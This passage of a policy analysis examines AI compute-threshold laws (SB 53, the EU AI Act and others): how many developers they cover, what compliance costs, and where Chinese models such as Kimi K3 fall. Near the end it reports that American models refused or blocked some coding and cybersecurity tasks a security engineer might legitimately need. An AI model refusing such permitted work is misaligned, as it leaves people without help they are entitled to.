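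California may widen its coverage. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations for the state to write baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, neither the compute threshold nor the revenue test would affect who must meet those standards. But these are recommendations, and the legislature would have to decide whom to include.

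### How fast the numbers could grow

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Kumar and Manning projected the compute developers would use for training each year, divided it among models of different sizes based on the pattern of earlier years, and counted the models above each threshold. They expected the number of models added to grow each year.

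Those are counts of models, but most of the duties that cost money fall on companies. Epoch's list averages 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, Kumar and Manning's ranges would mean roughly 37 to 111 developers above 10^25 and 16 to 54 above 10^26. The real numbers could well be lower, because the companies with the most computing power also release the most models.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached broadly similar results for the higher threshold. Its central forecast was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The conservative, central and aggressive forecasts for 2030 were 61, 235 and 528. The differences between scenarios depend mostly on whether investment keeps growing and whether it is spread over many developers or concentrated in a few.

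Events since then are more consistent with the lower figures. In Epoch's central scenario, the compute of the largest training run grew 4.6-fold a year. At that pace, a run of more than 2 × 10^27 FLOP should have followed Grok 4 within a year, but Grok 4 was still the largest known run when Epoch last summarized its findings. Developers may have kept larger runs secret. They have also had good reason to delay larger runs, since Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using large amounts of compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long and expensive run.

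Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest model. If the law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute, it would newly cover about 15 models a year through 2028, according to their median forecast. A narrower band gives about 7 a year, and a wider one about 22. All three counts stay nearly flat because the threshold rises as fast as the models' compute.

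Judging by Epoch's list, a moving threshold set at a tenth of Grok-3's compute would have covered five companies in mid-2025. That threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the six models with estimates above it came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The eight models without numerical estimates all came from OpenAI and Google, so they could not add a sixth company.

A moving threshold has its own drawbacks. A developer could not be sure before training whether the law would apply, because a rival might move the threshold in the meantime. One company could also raise it for everyone by training a huge but inefficient model. After Grok 4, the threshold would have been about 5 × 10^25, and a more efficient model could have performed just as well while staying below it.

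### Would a lower federal threshold reach start-ups?

In October and November 2026, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP because it would eventually cover start-ups. He would be right if compute were the only test, since young companies have already trained models at that scale. Inflection reported training Inflection-2 with 10^25 FLOP, and Mistral trained Mistral Large with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25.

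A well-funded start-up can also raise the money for a training run of 10^25. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.6 × 10^25. At that rate, a run of 10^25 would cost roughly $10 million. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 implies that many developers outside today's leading group would exceed the threshold.

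A revenue test changes the result. If a federal law set the threshold at 10^25 but kept California's $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties, a start-up could train a model of any size and owe only the lighter duties until its revenue passed that amount, when few people would still call it a start-up. The exception is a small laboratory owned by a large corporation, because the parent's revenue counts too, but such a laboratory can draw on its parent's lawyers and money. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a rule like Europe's, which has no revenue test, but weak against one like California's.

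A rule that burdens start-ups does not necessarily help China. A company training at 10^25 uses about a fiftieth of the computation that went into Grok 4, but since Kaplan's disclosure it is less safe than it was in 2025 to assume that slowing such a company down could not affect the frontier. A small company with unusually good methods might come closer to the frontier than its compute suggests. No start-up on Epoch's list has done so, but a lawmaker choosing a low threshold should take the possibility seriously.

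### Do developers stay below the line on purpose?

Economists have studied threshold avoidance closely in France, where many labor laws apply once a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found unusually many firms just below 50 employees and unusually few just above. They estimated that the rules acted like a 2.3 percent tax on labor and cost the country 3.4 percent of GDP, largely because French wages do not fall to offset the burden.

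Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, studied the same threshold and found much less damage. In their model, crossing it costs a firm about one year of an average employee's salary, and removing the rules would raise productivity by about 0.3 percent. Both studies find that firms bunch below the threshold, and Gourio and Roys's estimate suggests that even a modest cost can cause this.

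The French firms could easily avoid their threshold, because an employer with 49 workers gives up very little by not hiring one more. Similarly, a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could trim it by a tenth with little loss, but one planning 5 × 10^26 would have to give up four-fifths of its computation to get down to 10^26. Avoidance is therefore plausible only for runs that would have ended slightly above a threshold.

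To escape California's law altogether, a company would have to forgo every training run above 10^26 operations. That includes runs for models it uses only internally, to teach the smaller models it sells.

Public data show no bunching below the European threshold so far. Six of the 33 models on Epoch's list have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, just above the threshold, whereas a developer trying to avoid the AI Act would stay below it. But this is weak evidence, because developers trained all six before the Act's duties began in August 2025. The estimates are also too rough to separate a model at 0.9 × 10^25 from one at 1.1 × 10^25, while French statistics are precise enough to separate firms with 49 employees from those with 50.

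Better algorithms explain the low compute figures for Anthropic's models more simply than an attempt to avoid the American threshold does, and they would have saved Anthropic money with or without SB 53. According to the passage that backslashN quotes, many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, whereas a company dodging the threshold would have gone as close to it as it could. If Anthropic also has one larger model, keeping the others below the threshold saves it only some model reports.

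## What does compliance cost?

The extra work that compute-threshold rules require probably costs a leading American developer between 0.1 and 1 percent of what it spends each year on computing for research. At the recent growth rate of training compute, that would delay the developer by six hours to two and a half days. These figures are based on outside estimates because no covered developer appears to have published its compliance costs. A rule that delayed releases for weeks would do much more damage, most of which would not show up in estimates of monetary cost.

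### How much of the work is new

A large frontier developer has to write a safety framework, test its new models, publish a report on each one, report serious incidents and protect its models' weights (their trained parameters) from theft. Illinois will add a yearly audit from 2028. This work requires lawyers and compliance staff, but the law adds to a company's costs only when it requires work the company would not have done anyway.

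Leading developers already did much of what SB 53 requires. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Anthropic said when it endorsed the bill that it already shared its safety research, documented its adversarial testing and explained its decisions to release models. Both supported the bill, so they had a reason to describe the burden as light, but the companies' published frameworks and model cards support their claims.

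The new work is mostly administrative. A company must send incident reports to a state office by a deadline, summarize its internal risk assessments for that office, and check that it follows its own framework, because a breach now carries a penalty. New York and Illinois also require the disclosure statements.

Security could be the most expensive part of compliance if a regulator set a demanding standard, such as protection against a foreign intelligence service. SB 53 only requires a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased model weights and to follow that description. The EU requires adequate cybersecurity, but a developer already has a strong commercial reason to protect a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

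### Official and independent estimates

California's official figures cover only what the law costs the state. In *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated the Department of Justice's share at about $2 million a year for eight staff. The committee analyzed a July version of the bill, which still required yearly outside audits from 2030, but did not estimate what an audit would cost a company.

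The governor's budget for 2026–27 asked for slightly more. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the request as $2.2 million and eight posts for the Department of Justice, plus $618,000 and two posts for the emergency services office that receives the incident reports. A regulator's budget is a poor guide to a company's costs, but planning for ten staff suggests that the state does not expect a large volume of paperwork.

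Stricter regulation would cost more. The *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026), sent to California's attorney general in January, examined a proposed measure to create a state commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies. It estimated that the measure would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and that the companies would pay most of this through fees and penalties. Split among several developers, that would probably be less than $25 million each, in addition to the cost of their own compliance work.

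Rules that cover many businesses cost far more in total. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes estimates totaling about $3.4 billion in the first year for California's regulations on privacy, cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. One part of those regulations would cost each business only $21,874 to $32,810. The total is large because many businesses have to comply, whereas the American compute threshold probably covers five.

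The most detailed estimate of developers' compliance costs is in the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit. The analysis priced the strictest draft of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the European Parliament had proposed, and counted only work that the draft would add to what developers already did. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it assumed that five extra staff would spend three months on internal evaluations, at San Francisco salaries of €200,000 to about €425,000 a year. It added a third to that time for each tenfold increase in compute, reaching 5.3 months at 10^26 FLOP.

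The table gives its figures for a model at 10^26 FLOP, along with the items it did not price.

| Work | Did leading developers already do it? | Estimated extra cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | Yes | €644,000 |
| External evaluations | Some, often through nonprofits | €410,000 |
| Technical documentation and quality management | Partly, through model cards | €360,000 |
| Safety framework | Yes | No separate figure |
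| Incident reports to a public authority | Not as a legal duty | No figure |
| Security of weights | Yes, for commercial reasons | No figure |
| Independent compliance audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Not generally | No figure |

The priced items come to about €1.4 million, which The Future Society calculated as 0.07 percent of a total investment of almost €2 billion. The share was 0.42 percent for models at 10^25 FLOP and 1.34 percent for models at 10^24 FLOP. It rises as models get smaller because much of the work is the same regardless of size.

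These percentages understate the relative cost of compliance, because nearly all of the €2 billion is the price of chips and other hardware that a developer can use again for its next model. The organization was also arguing for stricter rules when it published the estimate, and it called its arithmetic back-of-the-envelope. On the other hand, it estimated the cost of complying with a more demanding draft than the one that became law. Even if every item cost ten times as much, the total would be only €14 million per model.

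### Scott Alexander's calculation

The best-known attempt to relate such costs to the race with China is Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He considered SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law together. He thought their main expense was testing whether a model could help someone attack infrastructure or build a biological weapon.

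Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already ran similar tests. Alexander estimated their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million. Since companies pay higher salaries, he assumed a developer would need $25 million to do the same work. He expected training GPT-6, then OpenAI's next major model, to cost $25 billion to $75 billion. By these estimates, the testing would add at most 0.1% to the cost of training.

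Alexander then asked people at AI companies whether this estimate seemed right. They said most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent of training costs. He added roughly another 1 percent for outside audits and technology to track where chips are, which he thought safety advocates would try to have required next.

He assumed that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China. If each unit of training costs 2 percent more, the same money buys about 2 percent less training, so a tenfold advantage falls to about 9.8-fold.

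The weakest number in the calculation is the price of the training run. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu use a formula that converts compute into money, set out in Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's top speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The cost estimate assumes that each chip has a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, that the main training run achieves 15 to 35 percent of that speed, and that each chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25 percent and $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. Across the full ranges, the cost is about $120 million to $560 million. It would be higher if much of the computation were reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently.

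Other estimates are similar or lower. Harned reports in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that, while SB 1047 was pending, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the cost of a 10^26 run at $70 million to $100 million. Poleg writes in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Alexander's $25 billion is at least 45 times the cost of a run at the American threshold.

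### Which budget should the cost be compared with?

The same $25 million is a much larger share of the final training run's cost once that cost is corrected. But the $25 million could also be compared with other budgets, and the choice of budget changes the share several hundredfold.

| Budget | Size | $25 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's assumed training run | $25–75 billion | 0.03–0.1% |
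| One training run of 10^26 FLOP | $120–560 million | 4–21% |
| Anthropic's research compute, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 0.6% |
| OpenAI's research compute, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.5% |
| All of Anthropic's compute, third quarter of 2026, annualized | About $40 billion | 0.06% |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026, annualized | $68 billion | 0.04% |

The second row is the least favorable to the rules. If a developer had to take $25 million out of a single 10^26 run, a tenfold compute lead could fall to 7.9-fold. But $25 million is Alexander's figure for a year of testing, which would normally cover several models, and a company would have no reason to take the money only from its final training runs.

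Those runs are a small part of the cost of building a model. Denain and Wu found that they accounted for only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never released. A full year's spending on research compute is the better comparison, because it covers all the compute a developer must pay for to advance, and the company can choose which of that work to cut.

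Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training its models and about $2.7 billion for running them for customers. Spending has since risen steeply. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 (*Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), and Josh You puts the cost at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

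Those recent totals include the cost of serving customers. If research still takes about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute, as it did in 2025, the company now spends about $24 billion a year on research. That share may well have fallen as sales grew, but even at 25 percent the research budget would be $10 billion. Alexander's $25 million is about 0.1 percent of $24 billion and 0.25 percent of $10 billion.

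Alexander's percentages are therefore sounder than his reasoning. He greatly overestimated the price of one training run, but a leading company's research compute for a year now costs about as much as the low end of his range. His higher figure also still holds, since a thousandth of $25 billion is $25 million, and ten times that is $250 million, about 1 percent of $24 billion.

Revenue is useful mainly for judging whether a company can afford the compliance work. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, it takes in $25 million, Alexander's figure for a year of testing, in a little over three hours. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 24 times that figure.

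The same $25 million would be a serious burden for a much smaller developer. MiniMax, a Chinese company whose accounts Denain and Wu studied, spent $141 million on research compute in a year, and $25 million would be 18 percent of that. An American company of that size would probably fall below the revenue threshold in the state laws and owe only the lighter duties. The EU has no revenue test, but The Future Society's figures suggest that compliance there would cost closer to €1 million per model at 10^25 FLOP.

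### From money to days

The capability gap is a length of time, so a cost matters to the race only through the delay it causes. Suppose that the compute a developer can afford grows g-fold a year, and that compliance raises the price of each unit of compute by a share c. The same money then buys only 1/(1 + c) as much. The developer reaches any given scale late by the time t that growth takes to make up the difference:

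g^t = 1 + c, so t = ln(1 + c) ÷ ln(g)

With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, a compliance cost of 0.1 percent sets a developer back by about six hours, a cost of 1 percent by about 2.4 days, and a cost of 10 percent by about 23 days. Alexander's figure of 2 percent means a delay of 4.8 days, while the tenfold compute lead he started from equals about 18 months of growth at the same rate.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Across that interval, a compliance cost of 1 percent equals 2.0 to 2.6 days of growth, and a cost of 10 percent equals 19 to 25 days. Slower growth is a real possibility, since no known training run has used more compute than Grok 4's. If compute only doubled each year, the same costs would equal 5 and 50 days of growth.

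Under the formula, the lag is constant. A developer that pays an extra 1 percent every year stays 2.4 days behind where it would have been, rather than losing another 2.4 days each year. A small lag could grow somewhat if each generation of models helps to build the next, which the formula does not include.

It also assumes, not quite accurately, that capability depends on compute and that developers can buy compute at a steady price. Better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent progress, according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. Including them in the growth rate would shorten the delay from a given cost. But evaluations may also occupy some researchers who would otherwise improve the algorithms, and their time is harder to replace than money. This is probably part of what Alexander's contacts meant by "personnel".

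Opponents of the rules have a stronger case when they argue that costs could add up. Alexander allows that his estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten such burdens. Ten separate costs of 10 percent, compounded, would reduce a tenfold compute lead to 3.9-fold and set a developer back by more than seven months. No enacted compute-triggered rule comes close to this, but the risk of accumulation explains why an opponent might resist a law whose own cost is trivial.

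### Has either law delayed a release?

A rule can delay the public release of a finished model even if the company spends little on compliance. By the formula above, a two-week delay does as much harm as a 6 percent rise in costs. For a company with a research compute budget of $24 billion, that would be like losing about $1.4 billion, far more than any published estimate of compliance spending.

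The Future Society estimates that 5.3 months of internal evaluations would cost €644,000 in salaries, but this figure doesn't account for delays to a model's release. If a developer began the evaluations only after training ended and waited for the results, the release would be delayed by more than five months. Developers can avoid most of that delay by testing early versions of a model during training or by assigning more people. SB 53 doesn't prescribe how long testing must last, and it lets a developer publish its report on the day of release.

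Since the EU duties began in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, no developer appears to have publicly blamed either law for a late or withheld model. The Apple and Meta products that opponents cited as withheld from Europe date from 2024, before either set of duties applied, so they are not evidence of the systemic-risk duties' effects.

The absence of reported delays is only moderate evidence that there were none. A company that postponed a launch by three days to finish a report would have no reason to announce it. The EU's record is also short. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the Commission could not enforce the rules during the first year, so a developer could have treated that year as a trial period.

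Long delays are harder to hide, and companies that lobbied against the rules would have good reason to publicize them. Someone would therefore probably have noticed delays of several months, but delays of a few days may well have gone unnoticed. Comparing the American and European release dates of the same models before and after August 2025 could reveal these shorter delays. The comparison would not work for SB 53, because companies rarely release a model in other states before California.

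A late release also does less harm to the capability gap than to market share. Under SB 53, the report on a new model is due when the developer releases the model to others, so the developer's researchers can use the finished model to build the next one while colleagues complete the report. But customers have to wait, and some may choose a competitor.

### Do the state laws diverge?

The patchwork objection is that fifty modest laws could add up to a heavy burden. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* predicts a patchwork of frontier AI laws without federal legislation, and compares California's role to its earlier one in state privacy law. The strongest form of the objection concerns the number of authorities more than the number of documents. Each state's attorney general could interpret the same framework differently, and a company that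 broke its framework could face a penalty in every state with such a law.

As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws in force, so companies do not yet bear the cost of complying with several at once. The texts of the laws suggest that this cost will be low, because their shared definitions let a company write one framework and publish it once.

The three laws differ mainly in deadlines, filings and audits. California requires incident reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, so a company that reports imminent threats within 24 hours and all other incidents within 72 hours meets the strictest deadline in each case. None of the three laws forbids something that another requires, so a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest rule on each point.

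Of these differences, only the Illinois audit is likely to cost much. If other states copied it but each required its own auditor and standard, companies would pay repeatedly for nearly the same examination, whereas accepting a single audit would add almost no cost. Guidance on how to comply would likewise add costs mainly if it differed between states. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* lists how detailed a framework must be among the choices California still has to make, and states with identical statutes could choose differently.

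Suppose, as an extreme case, that all fifty states passed such a law, that work done for one state did not count in another, and that each law cost as much as The Future Society estimated for the strict European draft. Compliance would then cost about €71 million per model. A company that released five models a year would pay about €350 million, or roughly 1.5 percent of a $24 billion research compute budget, which is equivalent to a delay of three to four days.

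That calculation leaves out the time managers and researchers would spend dealing with fifty regulators, and the risk that one of them would delay a release. Those are better reasons for a single national rule than the cost of the paperwork.

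## Do Chinese models fall below the thresholds?

The leading Chinese models are probably all below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the largest are at or above the European threshold of 10^25. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Developers would have no duties for models of that size under the three state laws, even if those laws applied to Chinese companies. The exemption would save Chinese developers a few days at most, and their models fall below the American threshold mainly because they are short of chips.

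### The estimates

Most of the available figures come from two sources. Epoch AI publishes estimates for American and Chinese models with confidence labels. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham 2026) calculates figures for Kimi K3 and LongCat 2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan.

*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* states that DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, but the model's row in the table uses an assumed number of training tokens. The low end of the range uses the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot reported for an earlier model in *Kimi K2* (2025), and the high end uses the 35 trillion that Meituan disclosed for LongCat.

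| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Source | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Epoch AI | Factor of 3 |
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu (now Z.ai) | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Epoch AI | Factor of 10 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI | Factor of 30 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Epoch AI | Factor of 10 |
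| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 (preview) | 4.6 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^25 | Formula, with the active parameters above | Token count assumed |
| LongCat 2.0 | Meituan | June 2026 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Cunningham | Order of magnitude |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.4 × 10^25 | Cunningham | Token count assumed |

None of these estimates reaches 10^26. Only Qwen3-Max's margin of error is wide enough to include 10^26, because its estimate is little more than a guess. LongCat's estimate is so close to the European threshold that the formula cannot show whether the model is above or below it.

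The Qwen and GLM figures are more than a year old, and the current models in both families may well have used more compute. Zhipu has since released GLM-5.2, but there appears to be no public estimate of its training compute. ByteDance, which makes the Doubao models, had one model on Epoch's mid-2025 list of those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

But newer models do not always use more compute. Zhipu had two models on that list, yet Epoch puts the later GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 at less than half the European threshold. Either the company moved to designs that need less compute or the earlier estimates were too high.

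### Working out Kimi K3

The Kimi K3 estimate depends on the model's active parameters and its training tokens, but Moonshot AI has published only the parameter count. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, and its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the same active count. An outside estimate of 65 billion, made before Moonshot released these details, was too low partly because the components that process every token were larger than expected.

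For the number of tokens, Cunningham borrowed LongCat's 35 trillion. The standard formula then gives:

6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Cunningham's published figure of 2.4 × 10^25 is about 10% higher, but the difference matters little because the token count is a guess. The next table shows how the result changes with other inputs.

| Training tokens | With 65 billion active parameters | With 104 billion active parameters |
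|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion (as for Kimi K2) | 6.0 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| 35 trillion (as for LongCat 2.0) | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| 70 trillion | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 160 trillion | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

With the correct parameter count, K3's main training run would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold. That is implausible, since it is more than ten times what Moonshot used for K2. The run would fall below the European threshold only if Moonshot used fewer than 16 trillion tokens. That is possible, but it would mean Moonshot trained a much larger model on hardly any more data than it used for K2.

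The laws also count later training, which the formula leaves out. If Moonshot used only 15.5 trillion tokens, 3.4 percent more computation would have taken K3 past 10^25. Its later training probably used much more than that. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine specialized versions of the model and then combined their abilities in a single model. It also created 51.2 million simulated computer environments for reinforcement learning and testing. K3 is therefore almost certainly above the European threshold.

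Later training is less likely to have taken K3 past the American threshold. If the main run used 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, everything else would have had to use about 3.6 times as much to cross it. That would be extreme for a 2026 model, but the compute used for reinforcement learning has been growing so fast that such a ratio can't be ruled out. Moonshot could remove most of the doubt by publishing its token count and the compute it used after the main run.

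Moonshot's models may not stay below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP for long. By the same formula, K2's main run took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025, and K3 used three to seven times as much a year later, depending on the token count. If Moonshot keeps increasing its compute at that rate, it will cross the threshold within one or two more generations.

### Why the figures are so low

American export controls keep Chinese developers from buying the most advanced chips. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot's president said the company knew it did not have "the luxury to simply scale up compute". Moonshot trained K2 Thinking on Nvidia's H800, which lags behind the best American systems, according to Zhang (2025).

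Chinese chips are a slow substitute for Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips would need about 49 days for a training run the size of K3's, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of Nvidia GB300 chips could in theory finish in about five days. At those speeds, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 200 days on the Huawei chips and about three weeks on the Nvidia ones.

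Cunningham estimates that the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the computation needed to develop a model, so a company also needs a large cluster for many months before that run begins. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Chinese companies have some ways around the chip shortage. Meituan trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, although Epoch AI (2026) thinks that Chinese companies rarely use domestic chips for the main training of large models. Companies can also rent chips abroad. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says renting is easy and thinks it makes part of the export controls pointless, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

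Money is now a weaker constraint, at least for Moonshot, whose latest funding round grew to $3.5 billion. At American prices, the final training run for a 10^26 FLOP model costs $120 million to $560 million, so the round could pay for one even if the rest of the development cost four times as much as that run.

Chinese developers have adapted by building sparse models, which use a small part of their parameters for each token. K3 contains 896 sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to 16 of them, plus two that process every token. LongCat uses about 3 percent of its parameters for each token. Cunningham calculates that training LongCat on the same text with every parameter active would have taken 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The equivalent figure for K3 is 5.9 × 10^26, more than the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run. These figures overstate what sparsity saves, because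 a model that used all its parameters for every token would also be more capable.

Moonshot itself reports a smaller efficiency gain, saying that K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much improvement from each unit of computation as K2's did. If that holds at K3's scale, training an equally good model with K2's methods would have taken about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model would have fallen below the American threshold even without the new methods.

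Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also keeps training compute low. Epoch AI cautiously estimates that it can make training several times more efficient. It doesn't take much data. Epoch says MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from exchanges with Claude, equal to about 0.3 percent of LongCat's training data.

A distilled model's compute total usually leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, so applying a threshold to that total counts only the smaller part of the computation. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, among others, of distilling its models without permission. But Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thinks K3's results are "impossible to explain through distillation alone", The Decoder reports.

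### Is low compute a regulatory advantage?

If a Chinese developer has no duties because its models are below 10^26, it avoids costs that an American rival above the threshold has to pay. For a leading American developer, those costs probably amount to a delay of six hours to two and a half days. The exemption can't be worth more than the costs it removes, so its value to a Chinese developer is of the same order.

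The chip shortage would exist with or without a threshold, so the exemption is still a gain for Chinese developers, however small. But the shortage leaves them in a position no developer would choose. The American threshold is about 4.6 times K3's estimated training compute, a gap that takes about a year to close at recent growth rates. An American company that limited its models to K3's level of compute to avoid SB 53 would give up a year's growth in training compute to save at most a few days.

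American companies can get the same exemption. The state laws do not distinguish between models by where they were trained, so an American start-up that trained a copy of K3 would have no duties either. Large American companies also train models below the threshold. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25, a speculative figure, and its open-weight gpt-oss-120b at 4.9 × 10^24, about the same as GLM-4.6. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were also below 10^26.

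The exemption for a single model helps a company less if it has already trained a larger one, because the company remains a frontier developer. In practice, the burden falls on companies that have done at least one very large training run, and every company known or believed to have done so is American. This difference between the two countries' developers is real, but it results from unequal access to chips.

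Even if Moonshot crossed the threshold, it might face only the lighter duties until its revenue reached $500 million, where the large-developer test starts. Gordon reports that its annual recurring revenue had passed $200 million by the time of a funding round in May 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance and Meituan earn far too much to benefit from the revenue test.

The argument that Chinese models use too little compute to be covered mostly fails in Europe. K3 is almost certainly above the EU's threshold, LongCat is close to it, and the AI Act has no revenue test. If a Chinese developer avoids the Act's duties on such a model, it will be because the Act does not reach the developer or the Commission does not enforce the duties.

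A threshold could still give Chinese developers a large advantage if the duties above it were much heavier. Suppose every model above 10^26 had to wait six months for a license. A Chinese company with a strong model at 2 × 10^25 could release it immediately and gain six months on any American rival that needed a run above 10^26 to get the same result. None of the four enacted laws imposes such a wait, but the example is a good reason to be careful about adding one to a rule triggered by compute alone.

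### Capable models that the threshold misses

The better argument from low compute is that the American threshold misses capable models. K3 came close to the leading American models on several tests with perhaps a fifth of the computation that triggers SB 53. Cunningham concludes that a threshold based on earlier model designs may become less and less useful for judging what a model can do.

DeepSeek's R1 is a similar case to K3. DeepSeek trained R1, its competitor to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1 is ten times higher. A large improvement can also take little extra computation. In Epoch AI's comparison, o1 scored 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o, the model from which OpenAI probably built it, scored 48 percent. The added training probably used less than a tenth of the computation in GPT-4o's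 main run, though part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered.

This objection is mainly about safety. If a model can help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, the danger is the same whether its developer used 2 × 10^25 FLOP or 2 × 10^26. Leaving the model trained with less compute out of a law does not slow American companies, but it means the public gets no safety framework, model report or incident reports for a system that may need them.

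Anyone worried that the threshold misses some models should want a lower threshold or a second trigger based on capability, either of which would bring more developers under the law. Repeal would leave those models uncovered and remove the duties that apply to the rest.

The gap also causes some competitive harm, because an exempt rival can offer a model with fewer safeguards. According to Moonshot's model card, Claude Fable 5 refused or fell back on 14 of the 80 tasks in the company's own coding benchmark, which includes some cybersecurity tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked 10. A security engineer who is repeatedly refused may well switch to Kimi, and American developers would lose market share.

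But the state laws do not require those safeguards. The companies chose them and would have reasons to keep them without any law. SB 53 holds a large developer only to its own framework, so it could delay but not stop a company that wanted to drop a safeguard in response to Kimi.

Some definitions of frontier AI don't use compute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, defines it by capability "without fixed thresholds for parameters or training compute". A law written that way could include K3 and leave out a large but mediocre model. But a developer could not know before training whether the law applied, which is why legislators chose compute.

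Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would be simpler and would cover K3. It would probably still miss R1, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and might miss DeepSeek V4 Pro. The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold. California's law has no such provision, so it would cover a model like K3 only if the legislature changed the definition.

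## Do the rules bind Chinese developers?

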